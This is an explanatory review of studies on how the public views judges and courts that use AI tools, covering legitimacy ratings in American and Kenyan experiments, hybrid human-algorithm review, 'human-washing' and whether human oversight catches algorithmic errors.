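Most of a judge's decisions never produce a known mistake, but observers may still think less of a judge for consulting an algorithm. In the experiment by Fine and colleagues, Americans rated judges who did so as less legitimate, though the difference was less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. In Kenya, people rated court decisions about equally legitimate whether a computer program or a human had done the legal research. The two experiments differed in task and country, and the American one compared AI with no help, while the Kenyan one compared it with human help.

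### Three judges and no known outcome

The 1,800 participants included roughly equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White Americans. Each read about a judge who relied on expertise alone, an AI tool alone, or both.

Besides rating legitimacy and fairness, participants picked words from a list to match the story. The researchers counted a positive word such as "honesty" as 1, a neutral word such as "procedure" as 0, and a negative word such as "biased" as −1, then combined these into a score.

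The table shows the average ratings. Its last two columns give Cohen's d for each judge who used AI, compared with the judge who relied on expertise alone.

| Measure | Expertise alone | Expertise and AI | AI alone | d, expertise and AI | d, AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Procedural fairness (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
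| Word score | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 | 0.40 | 1.24 |

For the word score, the combined spread was about 4.06 in the comparison with the AI-assisted judge and 4.67 in the comparison with the judge who used AI alone:

expertise and AI: (7.20 − 5.59) / 4.06 ≈ 0.4

AI alone: (7.20 − 1.41) / 4.67 ≈ 1.2

All of these differences are statistically significant, and the three judges rank in the same order on every measure, but the size of the penalty varies a lot between measures. A judge who consults AI loses very little legitimacy. On the word score, the loss is twice as large, and a judge who hands the decision to the tool makes a much worse impression on the public.

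A judge who relies entirely on the tool has gone beyond taking advice and given up their own judgment. Participants reacted much more strongly to this than to the use of AI as such. Consulting the tool lowered the judge's word score by 1.61 points, and giving up the judge's own expertise lowered it by another 4.18. One participant accepted AI "as long as their own expertise and thoughts are the main reasonings". Similarly, Ozer and colleagues' participants said that a judge who had followed an algorithm should have relied more on personal judgment.

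None of the three stories specifies whether the judge followed or overrode the tool, so the ratings of the AI-assisted judge may mix reactions from people who imagined the judge agreeing with it and people who imagined the judge rejecting it. The experiment also had no judge who consulted a human adviser, such as a probation officer, so it can't show whether participants objected to AI or to a judge needing help at all.

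### Why the penalty depends on the measure

The rating scales are mostly about judges in general, while the word score is about the story. Only one of the four items in the fairness score is about the judge in the story.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the story changed answers only to the question about the judge in it. The average of four items fell by 0.09 points when the judge consulted AI and by 0.23 when the judge used AI alone, so the answers to that one question must have fallen four times as far:

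expertise and AI: 4 × 0.09 = 0.36

AI alone: 4 × 0.23 = 0.92

If answers to the question had a spread of about one point, these would be d values of roughly 0.4 and 0.9, much closer to the results for the word score. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because the story may also have slightly changed opinions of judges in general. Fine and colleagues did not report results for the question separately, but their data are public, so other researchers could check.

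The legitimacy score is harder to interpret because it uses six statements about judges in general, and the paper does not make clear whether it also includes the question about the judge in the story. If it does not, the drop from 3.32 to 3.24 shows that reading about one judge's use of AI slightly lowered people's opinion of judges in general, which would be more worrying for courts than a small loss of standing for one judge.

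For the word score, participants chose words to match the story, so someone who picked "biased" may have meant the software and not the judge. A d of 1.2 therefore shows a strong negative reaction to the story, but not necessarily to the judge. People who chose many words could also affect the average more than people who chose a few.

The spread of the word scores also grew, from 3.17 for the judge who relied on expertise to 4.78 for the AI-assisted judge and 5.80 for the judge who used AI alone. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 1% of participants would have had a negative score for the first judge, 12% for the second and 40% for the third. These percentages are approximate, but the growing spread suggests that observers disagree more about judges who use AI, and a small fall in the average can hide a minority who object strongly.

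*AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* describes studies of a ruling's moral authority, as distinct from the judge's standing. People often treat the law as a signal of what others think is right, which the paper calls law's "halo". The more a court used AI, the less people saw its ruling as law and treated it that way. A judge could therefore keep a good reputation while their rulings lost some influence on what people think is right.

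Fine and colleagues also report that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than other participants did. However, the effect of AI on legitimacy did not differ significantly by race (p = 0.183), and Black participants did not give the judge who combined expertise with AI higher fairness ratings than White participants did. The first finding has some support elsewhere. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng in which racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judicial decisions more than the majority did.

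Fine and colleagues suggest that judges can influence how much the public trusts AI. Participants who thought judges had more trust in AI tools also trusted the tools more themselves. For each extra point of trust they attributed to judges, White participants' own trust was 0.38 points higher on average, and Black participants' was about 0.64 points higher. But the researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs, and people who like AI may assume that judges do too.

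### Bail and sentencing

Participants reacted more negatively to AI in sentencing than in bail, at least in the words they chose. The table shows the average word scores.

| | Expertise alone | Expertise and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 6.97 | 5.81 | 2.08 |
| Sentencing | 7.41 | 5.34 | 0.81 |

Consulting AI lowered the score by 1.16 points in the bail story (d of about 0.3) and by 2.07 in the sentencing story (d of about 0.5). Fine and colleagues found that AI's overall effect differed significantly between the two tasks. By a rough calculation from the published figures, this difference is clear for the judge who relied entirely on AI but borderline for the one who only consulted it. On the legitimacy scale, AI had about the same effect in both tasks.

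People may see a bail decision as mostly a prediction and a sentence as a judgment about what someone deserves, though the experiment did not test this explanation. One participant objected that AI leaves no room for "mitigating or aggravating circumstances", which matter more in sentencing than in bail decisions.

### Which parts of judging would people automate?

Bail and sentencing are decisions about a person's liberty. Judges also find the relevant law, analyse it and write up the result, and people may object less to automating some of these tasks than others.

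Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, asked 269 people in Lithuania about four stages of a judge's work. (The paper's introduction has 296, apparently with two digits swapped.) For each stage, participants chose which of five levels of automation, from none to full, would "best ensure the fairest verdict in most cases". The table paraphrases two of the levels.

| Stage | Low automation | Intermediate automation |
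|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The computer gathers and displays material and offers filters. | The computer also highlights what is relevant. |
| Analysing information | The computer makes predictions, and the human interprets the data. | The computer also interprets the data, and the human checks it. |
| Choosing a decision | Both rank the options, and the human's ranking takes priority. | The computer ranks the options and shows its reasons. |
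| Carrying out the decision | The computer acts once the human approves. | The computer acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. |

Forty percent of participants chose the intermediate level of automation for gathering information, compared with 17% to 21% for each of the three later stages, where low automation was the most common choice. The average preferred level was about half a point lower on the five-point scale for the later stages than for gathering information, and the later stages did not differ significantly from one another.

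Barysė and Sarel suggest that people may be more comfortable with automated information gathering because they use search engines every day. They also suggest that people may worry about confirmation bias, in which a judge forms an opinion early and then looks only for material that supports it. The survey did not test either explanation.

Part of the difference between stages may come from how the levels are described. In the first stage, an intermediate level of automation means that the computer highlights useful documents, but in the last it means that the computer goes ahead unless a human stops it in time. Someone who always wants a human in control could reasonably choose "intermediate" for the first stage and "low" for the last, without thinking that computers are worse at the last.

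The roughly 53 participants who worked in law preferred less automation than others in the final stage, which includes writing up the verdict. The extra difference was 0.29 points and barely statistically significant. Barysė and Sarel note that lawyers may distrust automation because of their experience in court, or may want to protect any income they earn by influencing judges' decisions.

The survey ran in May and June 2021, before most people had used software that could write a passable legal memo. The researchers recruited participants through a legal news site, Facebook groups, personal contacts and a university for older people, so the sample does not represent Lithuania. Participants gave their opinions about fair outcomes but did not rate a judge. Someone could think that judges reach fairer verdicts with less automation and still have just as much respect for a judge who uses more.

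American polls show a similar divide between support tasks and decisions about people. In the National Center for State Courts' *State of the State Courts 2024*, a poll of 1,000 registered voters, 71% supported courts using AI to explain legal jargon in plain language, 64% to translate documents, 64% to transcribe hearings, and 63% to run a chatbot that answers common questions. By contrast, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 42% of Americans found automated risk assessments acceptable for people up for parole, and 56% found them unacceptable.

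The two polls are six years apart, and the later one mentioned efficiency in its question, which may have encouraged people to say yes. Still, these figures hardly suggest that Americans oppose all AI in courts. None of the four popular tasks involves advising a judge on how to decide, so the later poll can't show whether such advice would lower a judge's standing.

The kind of dispute may matter as well as the task. Fujita and Watamura report in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* that acceptance of AI in legal decisions varied with the kind of dispute in two studies of 1,384 and 596 people in Japan. They studied preferences between human and AI adjudicators, not views of judges who take advice.

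### An AI clerk in Kenya

*The rule of law or the rule of robots?* (Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people see a court's decision as less legitimate when an AI clerk, rather than a human one, does the legal research. Judges already give much of this work to law clerks, assistants who look up cases and write memos.

*The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* surveyed 2,246 people in Kenya, in English or Swahili, with a sample that matched the population by age, gender and region. A manuscript of the paper cites nothing later than 2024, so the survey probably took place before 2025.

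In one story, the government makes it an offence to ride a bodaboda, a bicycle or motorcycle taxi, in a shopping mall, in order to prevent injuries to shoppers. Martin sees a violent attack inside a mall and rides his bodaboda in to stop it. This breaks the rule as worded but doesn't conflict with its purpose. Depending on the version, the court decides that he did or did not violate the rule, "guided by legal research performed by" either "a legal researcher" or "a special computer program".

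Each participant read four such stories about different rules, including one against sleeping in a train station and one against entering government buildings in swimwear. The type of clerk stayed the same in all four, so no participant saw both the human and the computer. After each story, participants rated their agreement with the sentence "The court's decision is legitimate" from 1 to 5.

Decisions guided by the computer program averaged 3.49 and those guided by the human researcher averaged 3.51, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.563). The difference was larger between decisions that followed the purpose of the rule, which averaged 3.59, and those that followed its wording, which averaged 3.40.

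Flanagan and colleagues registered in advance their prediction that the type of clerk would not matter. A non-significant result alone would be weak support for this, but they also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 25 times more likely if the type of clerk made no difference than if it did. The published figures give a rough 95% confidence interval from 0.09 points lower for the computer to 0.05 points higher, so a large penalty for the AI clerk is very unlikely in these stories.

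The exception was the story about sleeping in a train station, where the computer's research lowered legitimacy by 0.12 points (p = 0.039). This could be a real effect of the case, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of four stories. Even if the type of clerk made no difference in any of them, there would be about a 15% chance of at least one result that strong.

Flanagan and colleagues' paper is about AI law clerks, but the court decision that participants read referred to a "special computer program" and did not use the word "AI". This is a weakness of the experiment, because participants may have pictured a searchable database rather than a chatbot that reads the rule and argues for an interpretation.

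Every story also included a clerk, so although computer research was about as acceptable as human research, the experiment does not show whether either was as acceptable as a judge doing the research alone.

### Where judges draw the line

Judges also distinguish between tasks, though not always in the same way as the public. For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held focus groups in 2025 with 12 British judges, including five from the UK Supreme Court. They also cite a representative survey of judges in Portugal, who were wary of robot judges but enthusiastic about AI clerks.

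One British judge could accept a "cheap and cheerful AI tool" for a £500 dispute over a used car, but struggled to see a role for AI in deciding whether to send someone to prison or take children into care. Several judges thought AI could be useful for legal research if it stopped making up cases.

Their views on gathering information seem to contradict the Lithuanian survey, but people can want a computer to find the law and still want a judge to decide whom to believe. A judge who mostly handles trials put finding the facts "very much on the human side of the boundary", because it can mean deciding who is telling the truth. In the survey, Barysė and Sarel described the information judges need as legislation, similar cases and legal arguments.

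Some judges were more open to AI in sentencing than the American public seemed to be. They thought it could review the background and precedents and recommend a sentence. One argued that human involvement in minor cases was harmful because individual judges' preferences influence the result. American participants reacted more negatively to AI in sentencing than in bail. Courts could therefore adopt a tool that judges value for its consistency and find that the public likes it less than the courts expected.

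The judges worried about public opinion. One feared losing people's confidence "if the public suspects we're just rubber-stamping a machine's answer". The ratings from Fine and colleagues support this fear, since the judge who relied entirely on AI received by far the lowest word score.

We can't tell how common these opinions are from twelve judges, most of them from the higher courts. Judges in the highest courts also have unusually high expectations that judges will write their own judgments. Supreme Court justices in the study said they read the cases themselves, even after an assistant has summarised them, and write their own judgments. A judge with hundreds of small claims may not have the time or the wish to work this way.

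### Task, country or comparison?

The American and Kenyan experiments differ in so many ways that their results can't be compared directly.

| | Fine and colleagues | Flanagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Kenya |
| Task | Deciding bail or a sentence | Researching how a rule applies |
| Help without AI | None | A human legal researcher |
| Name for the technology | AI tool | Special computer program |
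| What participants rated | The judge and judges in general | The court's decision |
| Difference in legitimacy with AI | 0.08 points lower | 0.02 points lower (not significant) |

Much of the difference between the American and Kenyan results may arise because the Kenyan court had help even without AI, while the American judge did not. If people think less of judges who rely on anyone else, that would count against only the judge with AI in the American experiment. It would count against the court in both versions of the Kenyan experiment, so it would cancel out.

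Ozer and colleagues found this pattern within a single experiment, where the country and the task stayed the same. Participants blamed a judge more for a mistake made with advice than for one made without it, but whether the advice came from an algorithm or a probation officer made no significant difference. This is the best evidence for this explanation, although it concerns blame after a fatal mistake and not legitimacy when no mistake is known. Adding a human adviser to the stories by Fine and colleagues would test the explanation directly.

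The task probably matters too. The Kenyan rules concerned minor offences, and the program researched the law rather than predicting anyone's behaviour. The Lithuanian survey and the stronger reaction to AI in sentencing suggest that people become less comfortable as the computer gets closer to making the decision, or as the decision gets more serious. But neither shows that changing the task would remove the penalty altogether.

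There is less evidence that the country matters. Kenya's courts have a backlog of about 500,000 cases, so people there might be more willing to accept AI that speeds up justice. Flanagan and colleagues give the backlog as a reason to consider AI clerks, but they did not test whether it affected the ratings. They also did not ask Kenyans about an algorithm that advises on bail, which would have allowed a better comparison with the American results.

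The American and Kenyan results may also differ less than they seem to. The American penalty of 0.08 points lies just inside the rough range for the Kenyan result, which extends to 0.09 points. The two numbers are not equivalent, because the Kenyans rated a specific decision, while much of the American score concerned judges in general. The results really do differ if most of the American penalty fell on the one judge in the story, but they may not if it was spread evenly across all the questions.

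The right comparison for a real court depends on what the AI replaces. Jaitley and colleagues found that legal research was the most common use of AI among the federal judges they surveyed. A judge who gives an AI tool research that a clerk used to do is in much the same position as the Kenyan court. A judge who used to do the research alone is closer to the American comparison, although Fine and colleagues did not test research. In some chambers, the AI may instead replace a source like Wikipedia. Flanagan and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which Wikipedia articles influenced judges' reasoning, and argue that a program able to pass the bar exam is a better source than an anonymous editor. The public might agree, but people usually don't know that a judge has used either source unless the judge discloses it.

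## Does a human judge with the final say restore perceived fairness?

People rate a decision as less fair when an algorithm makes it than when a human judge does. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, this difference disappeared for most people when a judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even if the review was minimal. The researchers present their result partly as a warning that courts may win public acceptance for their procedure by keeping a judge in charge, even if the judge catches few of the algorithm's mistakes.

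### The human-AI fairness gap

Chen and colleagues measured the gap in two American experiments published in 2022. Each participant read about John Smith, a 25-year-old who loses an arbitration case over a damaged camera, fails to get bail on a drugs charge, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and the stories presented both as highly competent. In the bail story, for example, both could predict risk "to a very high degree of accuracy". Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the procedure was fair.

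In September 2020, 1,710 people took part in the first experiment. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. The table gives the averages for each story, calculated from the published regression results.

| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gap looks largest for sentencing, but the differences between the three gaps were not statistically significant. The type of case mattered more than who decided it. Participants thought an algorithm that gave John 15 years in prison was fairer than a human arbitrator who refused him a refund.

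The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story. With 5,086 people, it estimated the gap between the human and algorithm versions more precisely, at 0.58 points. The published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, which makes the gap a Cohen's d of about 0.33. A random reader of the human version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the algorithm version about 59% of the time.

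In some versions of the story, John also got a hearing, and in some the reasoning behind the decision was easy to follow. In the second experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and easily understood reasoning raised them by 0.30. Together these are about as large as the gap between human judges and algorithms, so people would probably rate an algorithm that offered both as about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". Both improvements raised the ratings of human judges at least as much, so they help an algorithm catch up only where human judges don't already offer them.

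In an exploratory analysis, participants' beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap in perceived fairness than their beliefs about whether John had a voice or whether the decision-maker understood his perspective. If that is right, a judge who checks an algorithm's recommendation could close the gap just by making the process look more careful, but the 2022 study did not include such a judge.

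### A judge reviews the recommendation

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach joined the original three researchers for the follow-up study, published in July 2026. The study again used sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions, but this time the decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority.

The researchers also varied how carefully the human worked. In announcing a seminar on an earlier draft, the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) describes thorough and brief reviews by judges with and without an algorithm. In a fifth version, the algorithm decides alone. A hurried judge might seem unfair with or without software, so the brief review without an algorithm helps researchers tell whether participants object to the hurry or to the algorithm.

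The hybrid procedure eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human's scrutiny was minimal. The gap closed completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals.

The "eliminated" difference may not be exactly zero, since every experiment has a margin of error. If the 7,651 participants were spread evenly over the five versions, and their ratings varied as much as in the 2021 experiment, the margin of error for comparing two versions would be about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. A study of this size could miss a small remaining penalty for the hybrid procedure, but would be very unlikely to miss one as large as the original gap.

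The result only partly fits the earlier finding on thoroughness. If people dislike algorithmic decisions because nobody seems to have considered the case properly, adding a judge should help, and a judge who reviews the case thoroughly should help more than one who reviews it briefly. But participants seem to have cared much more about whether a human was involved than about how much work the human did.

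### Police officers, school boards and refugees

An earlier study had found that the amount of human work does matter. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 people in the United States about three kinds of government decision: where to send police patrols, which pupils to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees. Each participant read all three stories with the same one of four procedures:

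- A human analyses the case and decides without an algorithm.
- An algorithm analyses the case, and a human always does a separate analysis before deciding (high involvement).
- An algorithm analyses the case, and the decision usually rests on that alone, although a human has the final say and sometimes does a separate analysis (low involvement).
- An algorithm decides, and no human can override it.

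The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7. The last row is for a separate question about how accurate participants thought the prediction would be.

| | Human alone | High involvement | Low involvement | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, all stories | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
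| Accuracy, all stories | 4.90 | 5.20 | 5.01 | 4.83 |

Participants rated the procedure with high human involvement as the fairest, significantly fairer than a human deciding alone (d of about 0.2). They rated low involvement, in which the official usually just accepts the algorithm's answer, about as fair as the human alone, with no significant difference. This second result resembles the one for judges.

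But the stories differed from the average. For school admissions, low involvement scored a statistically significant 0.29 points below the human alone and closed only about a third of the gap between the human and the algorithm. For policing, participants rated a police officer who decided alone no higher than a machine, so there was no gap to close. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that this reflects a loss of trust in the police after events such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. They also note that the school story had an admissions board while the others had a single official, which may have made the human procedure look better.

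Part of the advantage of high involvement came from a belief that it would be more accurate. Beliefs about accuracy did not explain the dislike of the algorithm deciding alone, since participants thought it would be about as accurate as a human. This conflicts with the exploratory analysis from 2022, in which such beliefs helped to explain the gap. Neither study randomly assigned these beliefs, so neither can show whether they affected participants' judgments.

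The sample is a weakness. Participants came from MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks; 63% were men, and nearly four-fifths had at least a four-year degree. The main tests also treated each person's three ratings as coming from three people, which makes differences look more certain than they are. However, the researchers found the same pattern with a method that accounts for the repeated ratings.

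Participants in this study clearly distinguished between high and low involvement, whereas those in the 2026 study seem not to have distinguished between thorough and brief review. This may be because an official with low involvement often does no analysis, while a judge who makes a brief review has at least looked at the case. People may also assume that judges are careful unless they learn otherwise, but not assume the same of immigration officers. No experiment has used both wordings for the same official.

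### Why did another study find a penalty?

Fine and colleagues found that Americans rated a judge who combined expertise with an AI tool slightly below one who used expertise alone, which seems to contradict the 2026 result. Much of the conflict comes from what each study compared. On fairness, Fine and colleagues found that a judge who relied entirely on AI scored 0.23 points below one who used expertise alone, while a judge who combined the two scored only 0.09 points below, so keeping the judge's expertise in the process closed about 60% of the gap. Both studies found that human involvement helps a lot, but they differ on whether any penalty remains.

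The leftover penalty is small enough that the choice of measure matters. A drop of 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 5 equals about 0.14 points on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the smallest difference the 2026 study could reliably detect, so there may be no conflict. But if the whole drop came from the one question about the judge in the story, it would equal about 0.54 points on the seven-point scale. That is nearly as large as the gap in the 2021 bail experiment, and the 2026 study would almost certainly have detected it.

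Sample composition is another possible explanation. About a third of Fine and colleagues' participants were Black, and in the 2026 study the hybrid procedure closed only part of the gap among Black liberals. A sample with many Black liberals should therefore show a larger average penalty. However, the effect of AI on legitimacy did not differ significantly by race in Fine and colleagues' data, which is evidence against this explanation.

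Other studies don't settle the question. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a 2018 study by Simmons, in which 600 people saw no difference in fairness between bail decisions that a judge made with and without the help of a "computer program". Even if those people were split into only two groups, the study would often miss a drop in perceived fairness as small as the one Fine and colleagues found. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, describes an earlier study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but purely human decisions still seemed fairest.

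The result for the judge who relied entirely on the AI tool is harder to reconcile with the 2026 study. That judge was still a human with the power to decide, so the arrangement resembles a hybrid procedure with minimal scrutiny. Yet participants rated it clearly less fair than a judge using expertise alone (d = 0.43), while participants in the 2026 study accepted minimal scrutiny.

The wording may explain this. A story in which a judge "relied entirely" on a tool leaves no room for the judge's own thinking, whereas a brief review leaves some. The low-involvement official, who sometimes does a separate analysis, also did nearly as well as a human alone. People may object strongly when a judge contributes nothing but be satisfied when the judge contributes very little. This would also fit participants' comments about abdication in the drunk-driving experiments by Ozer and colleagues. But the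 pattern comes from comparing studies with different officials, decisions and scales. Confirming it would require a single experiment that varies the judge's contribution in small steps, starting from nothing.

### Who still sees a gap?

Under the hybrid procedure, the gap in perceived fairness closed completely among White participants, including liberals, and among conservatives, apparently including Black conservatives. It remained among participants who were both Black and liberal, so neither trait alone is enough to explain the exception.

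A plausible explanation is that Black liberals are more likely to have heard, and to believe, that risk assessments repeat the racial bias in past arrests. A judge who only glances at the score would not remove that bias. If so, Black liberals are responding to a real weakness in the hybrid procedure that other participants overlook. Another explanation is that they expect human judges to use the algorithm's advice selectively against Black defendants. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people were more likely to depart from an algorithm's bail advice when doing so hurt Black defendants or helped white ones.

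Other findings on race go in the opposite direction. In the study of policing, schools and refugees, participants who identified as African American gave the algorithm deciding alone a higher rating for expected accuracy than other participants did (5.34 against 4.68 out of 7), and they gave higher fairness ratings overall. The online sample was not representative of Black Americans. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a study by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture in which the local police force had few Black members.

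Asking whether a group trusts algorithms may be misleading without also asking how it views human judges. The fairness gap is the difference between two ratings, so it can shrink because people think better of the machine or because they think worse of the human. A court whose judges have a poor reputation among Black residents might find a small gap in that group and wrongly take it as support for its software.

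### Human-washing

Chen and colleagues warn that their 2026 result points to a risk of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight could make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. If people approve of a brief review as readily as a thorough one, their approval is not evidence that anyone is checking the algorithm properly.

This could affect a court's choices. In an invented example, an algorithm wrongly recommends detention in 150 of every 1,000 cases. A thorough review takes 30 minutes per case and catches 90 of the mistakes, while a brief review takes 3 minutes and catches 15.

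| | Brief review | Thorough review |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' time per 1,000 cases | 50 hours | 500 hours |
| Mistaken detentions that remain | 135 | 60 |
| Perceived fairness | Same | Same |

The brief review saves the court 450 hours but wrongly detains 75 more people. If the public rated the brief review as less fair, the court would lose public trust by choosing it. When the ratings are the same, a court with a backlog has a strong incentive to shorten the review, because it can do so without losing that trust.

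The law can add to this incentive. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects people, with some exceptions, from decisions based entirely on automated processing. Such a rule distinguishes sharply between no human involvement and some, which is also roughly where public approval seems to change. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring that high-risk systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. But a judge using such a system may still not have time to oversee it.

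According to ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, explaining how an AI system reaches decisions can raise trust in AI-assisted rulings and make people less inclined to appeal when they lose. That is good for courts if the rulings are sound, but if they aren't, fewer appeals mean fewer mistakes come to light.

Showing that human-washing happens in real courts would require evidence of a flawed algorithm, a review that fails to correct it, and a public that approves anyway. The 2026 experiments provide evidence only of the public's approval. People who read that an algorithm predicts risk "to a very high degree of accuracy", as in the 2022 bail story, have little reason to demand a long review. A better test of human-washing would tell some participants that the algorithm often makes mistakes and measure whether this makes them care how long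 the judge spent on the case.

### Can reviewers catch the mistakes?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that human oversight usually fails. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight required. Green concludes that the policies therefore give legitimacy to faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing their flaws.

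Green's second point is a version of the human-washing objection, made several years before the 2026 experiments. The survey covered policies rather than public opinion, so it could not show that ordinary people find oversight reassuring. The experiments by Chen and colleagues provide evidence that they do, at least for courts.

Green's first point depends on how well people spot bad advice. Agudo and colleagues (2024) studied this in two experiments. Participants judged a series of defendants with help from what they were told was an AI system. Some saw the system's answer before making their own judgment and others saw it afterwards. When the answer was wrong, participants became less accurate, especially if they had seen it before judging.

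Timing probably matters because people who have already reached a view can compare the advice with it, while those who see the advice first may look for reasons to agree. A judge who opens a file with the recommendation on top and spends three minutes on the case is in the worse position. Recording a provisional decision before seeing the advice, as the radiologist who read the scan twice did, could help. But it takes nearly as long as deciding without the algorithm, which was supposed to save time.

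Professionals also have trouble recognising bad advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants were as likely to follow advice from a generic AI system that discriminated as from one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

Judges may do better than the participants in these experiments, who were not judges and had less at stake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk tools. But a reviewer also has to reject the right recommendations, and most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges were willing to disagree with the algorithm but mostly chose the wrong cases, which supports Green's conclusion for a different reason.

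Green proposes moving the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and the evidence. A court, for example, could test whether its judges catch errors planted in recommendations before it tells the public that a human is in charge.

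### Is the final say valuable in itself?

Defenders of the hybrid procedure can reply that a judge's authority is worth having even if the judge rarely uses it. A judge can make an exception for a case that the algorithm's designers never foresaw. Unlike an algorithm, a judge also has to answer for the decision, and in many American states has to face voters. On this view, people who approve of a brief review haven't been fooled, because they value having a person in charge and it gives them that.

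Some evidence suggests that human involvement can make algorithmic decisions seem fairer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated a procedure with low human involvement 0.20 points fairer than the algorithm alone, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how accurate participants thought each procedure was. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* also reports a study in which adding control over the outcome made algorithmic decisions seem fairer.

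But participants valued more than the human's authority. The official had the same authority with high involvement as with low involvement, and the only difference was that they made a separate analysis of every case. This raised perceived fairness by 0.36 points, more than the step from the algorithm alone to low involvement. That first step didn't test authority alone either, because the official with low involvement sometimes analysed the case too. When the policing and refugee placement stories were considered separately, low involvement was not rated significantly higher than the algorithm alone in either one.

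For judges, the 2026 result is more favourable to the reply, since the amount of scrutiny made no difference and the human's authority stayed the same. It is equally compatible with a less flattering explanation, that participants assumed even a quick look would catch serious mistakes. Researchers could separate the two by varying authority and scrutiny independently:

| | Judge can change the result | Judge cannot change the result |
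|---|---|---|
| **Thorough review** | A full hybrid procedure | A careful reader with no power |
| **Brief review** | Authority with little scrutiny | A formality |

If people value authority in itself, both procedures in the left-hand column should get high ratings, and the careful reader with no power should get low ones. If they mainly want someone to look at the case, the careful reader should get high ratings too.

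A second test would tell participants how often the judge's review corrects a wrong recommendation. If a review that corrects 1% of mistakes got the same rating as one that corrects 80%, people would clearly value something other than correcting mistakes. If the rating fell sharply at 1%, their approval of brief reviews would have depended on a false belief about how often those reviews correct mistakes. Mock jurors in the brain bleed case changed their verdicts when they learned an AI system's error rates, which gives some reason to expect a fall.

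Even if a judge's authority has value in itself, a court can't rely on that value when the judge has authority only on paper. The public will still blame a judge who has hundreds of files and three minutes for each, which is how a moral crumple zone forms. The defendant has someone to hold responsible but is no better protected from a wrong recommendation.

All of this evidence comes from observers, and a defendant may care more about how long the judge spent on the case. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want each procedure if the decision affected them personally, and the answers were about the same as for its use on the public. But these participants were only imagining being affected. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the British justice system, found no UK study of the effects on people whose own cases had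 gone through an AI-assisted process.

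## Does disclosing AI assistance make a ruling less legitimate?

The evidence suggests that a ruling loses little legitimacy when people know that AI only assisted the judge, and more when they know it wrote the text. But in these experiments the researchers told participants about the AI, so the results don't show how people react when a judge chooses to disclose it. In a real case, the people involved may never find out. Outside the courts, people who disclose that they used AI lose some trust, and people who are exposed by someone else lose more.

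### Volunteered, required or exposed

The public can learn that a judge used AI because the judge volunteers it, a rule requires disclosure, or an error exposes it. A judge who volunteers the information also shows openness, while one who discloses it under a rule shows only compliance. When an error exposes the use, observers learn that the judge used AI, that something went wrong and that nobody had told them, so any loss of trust could come from any or all of these.

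In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, voluntarily disclosed his use of AI in two opinions, one about insurance cover and the other about a longer criminal sentence. In each case he asked chatbots what a key term ordinarily means, and he described the queries in his opinion. Both opinions were concurrences, which a judge writes separately after agreeing with the court's result, so neither outcome depended on a chatbot's answer. According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, the first opinion went viral. Because Newsom had published his method, others could criticise it. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, uses the two opinions as case studies of how a chatbot's interface shapes the way judges use its answers.

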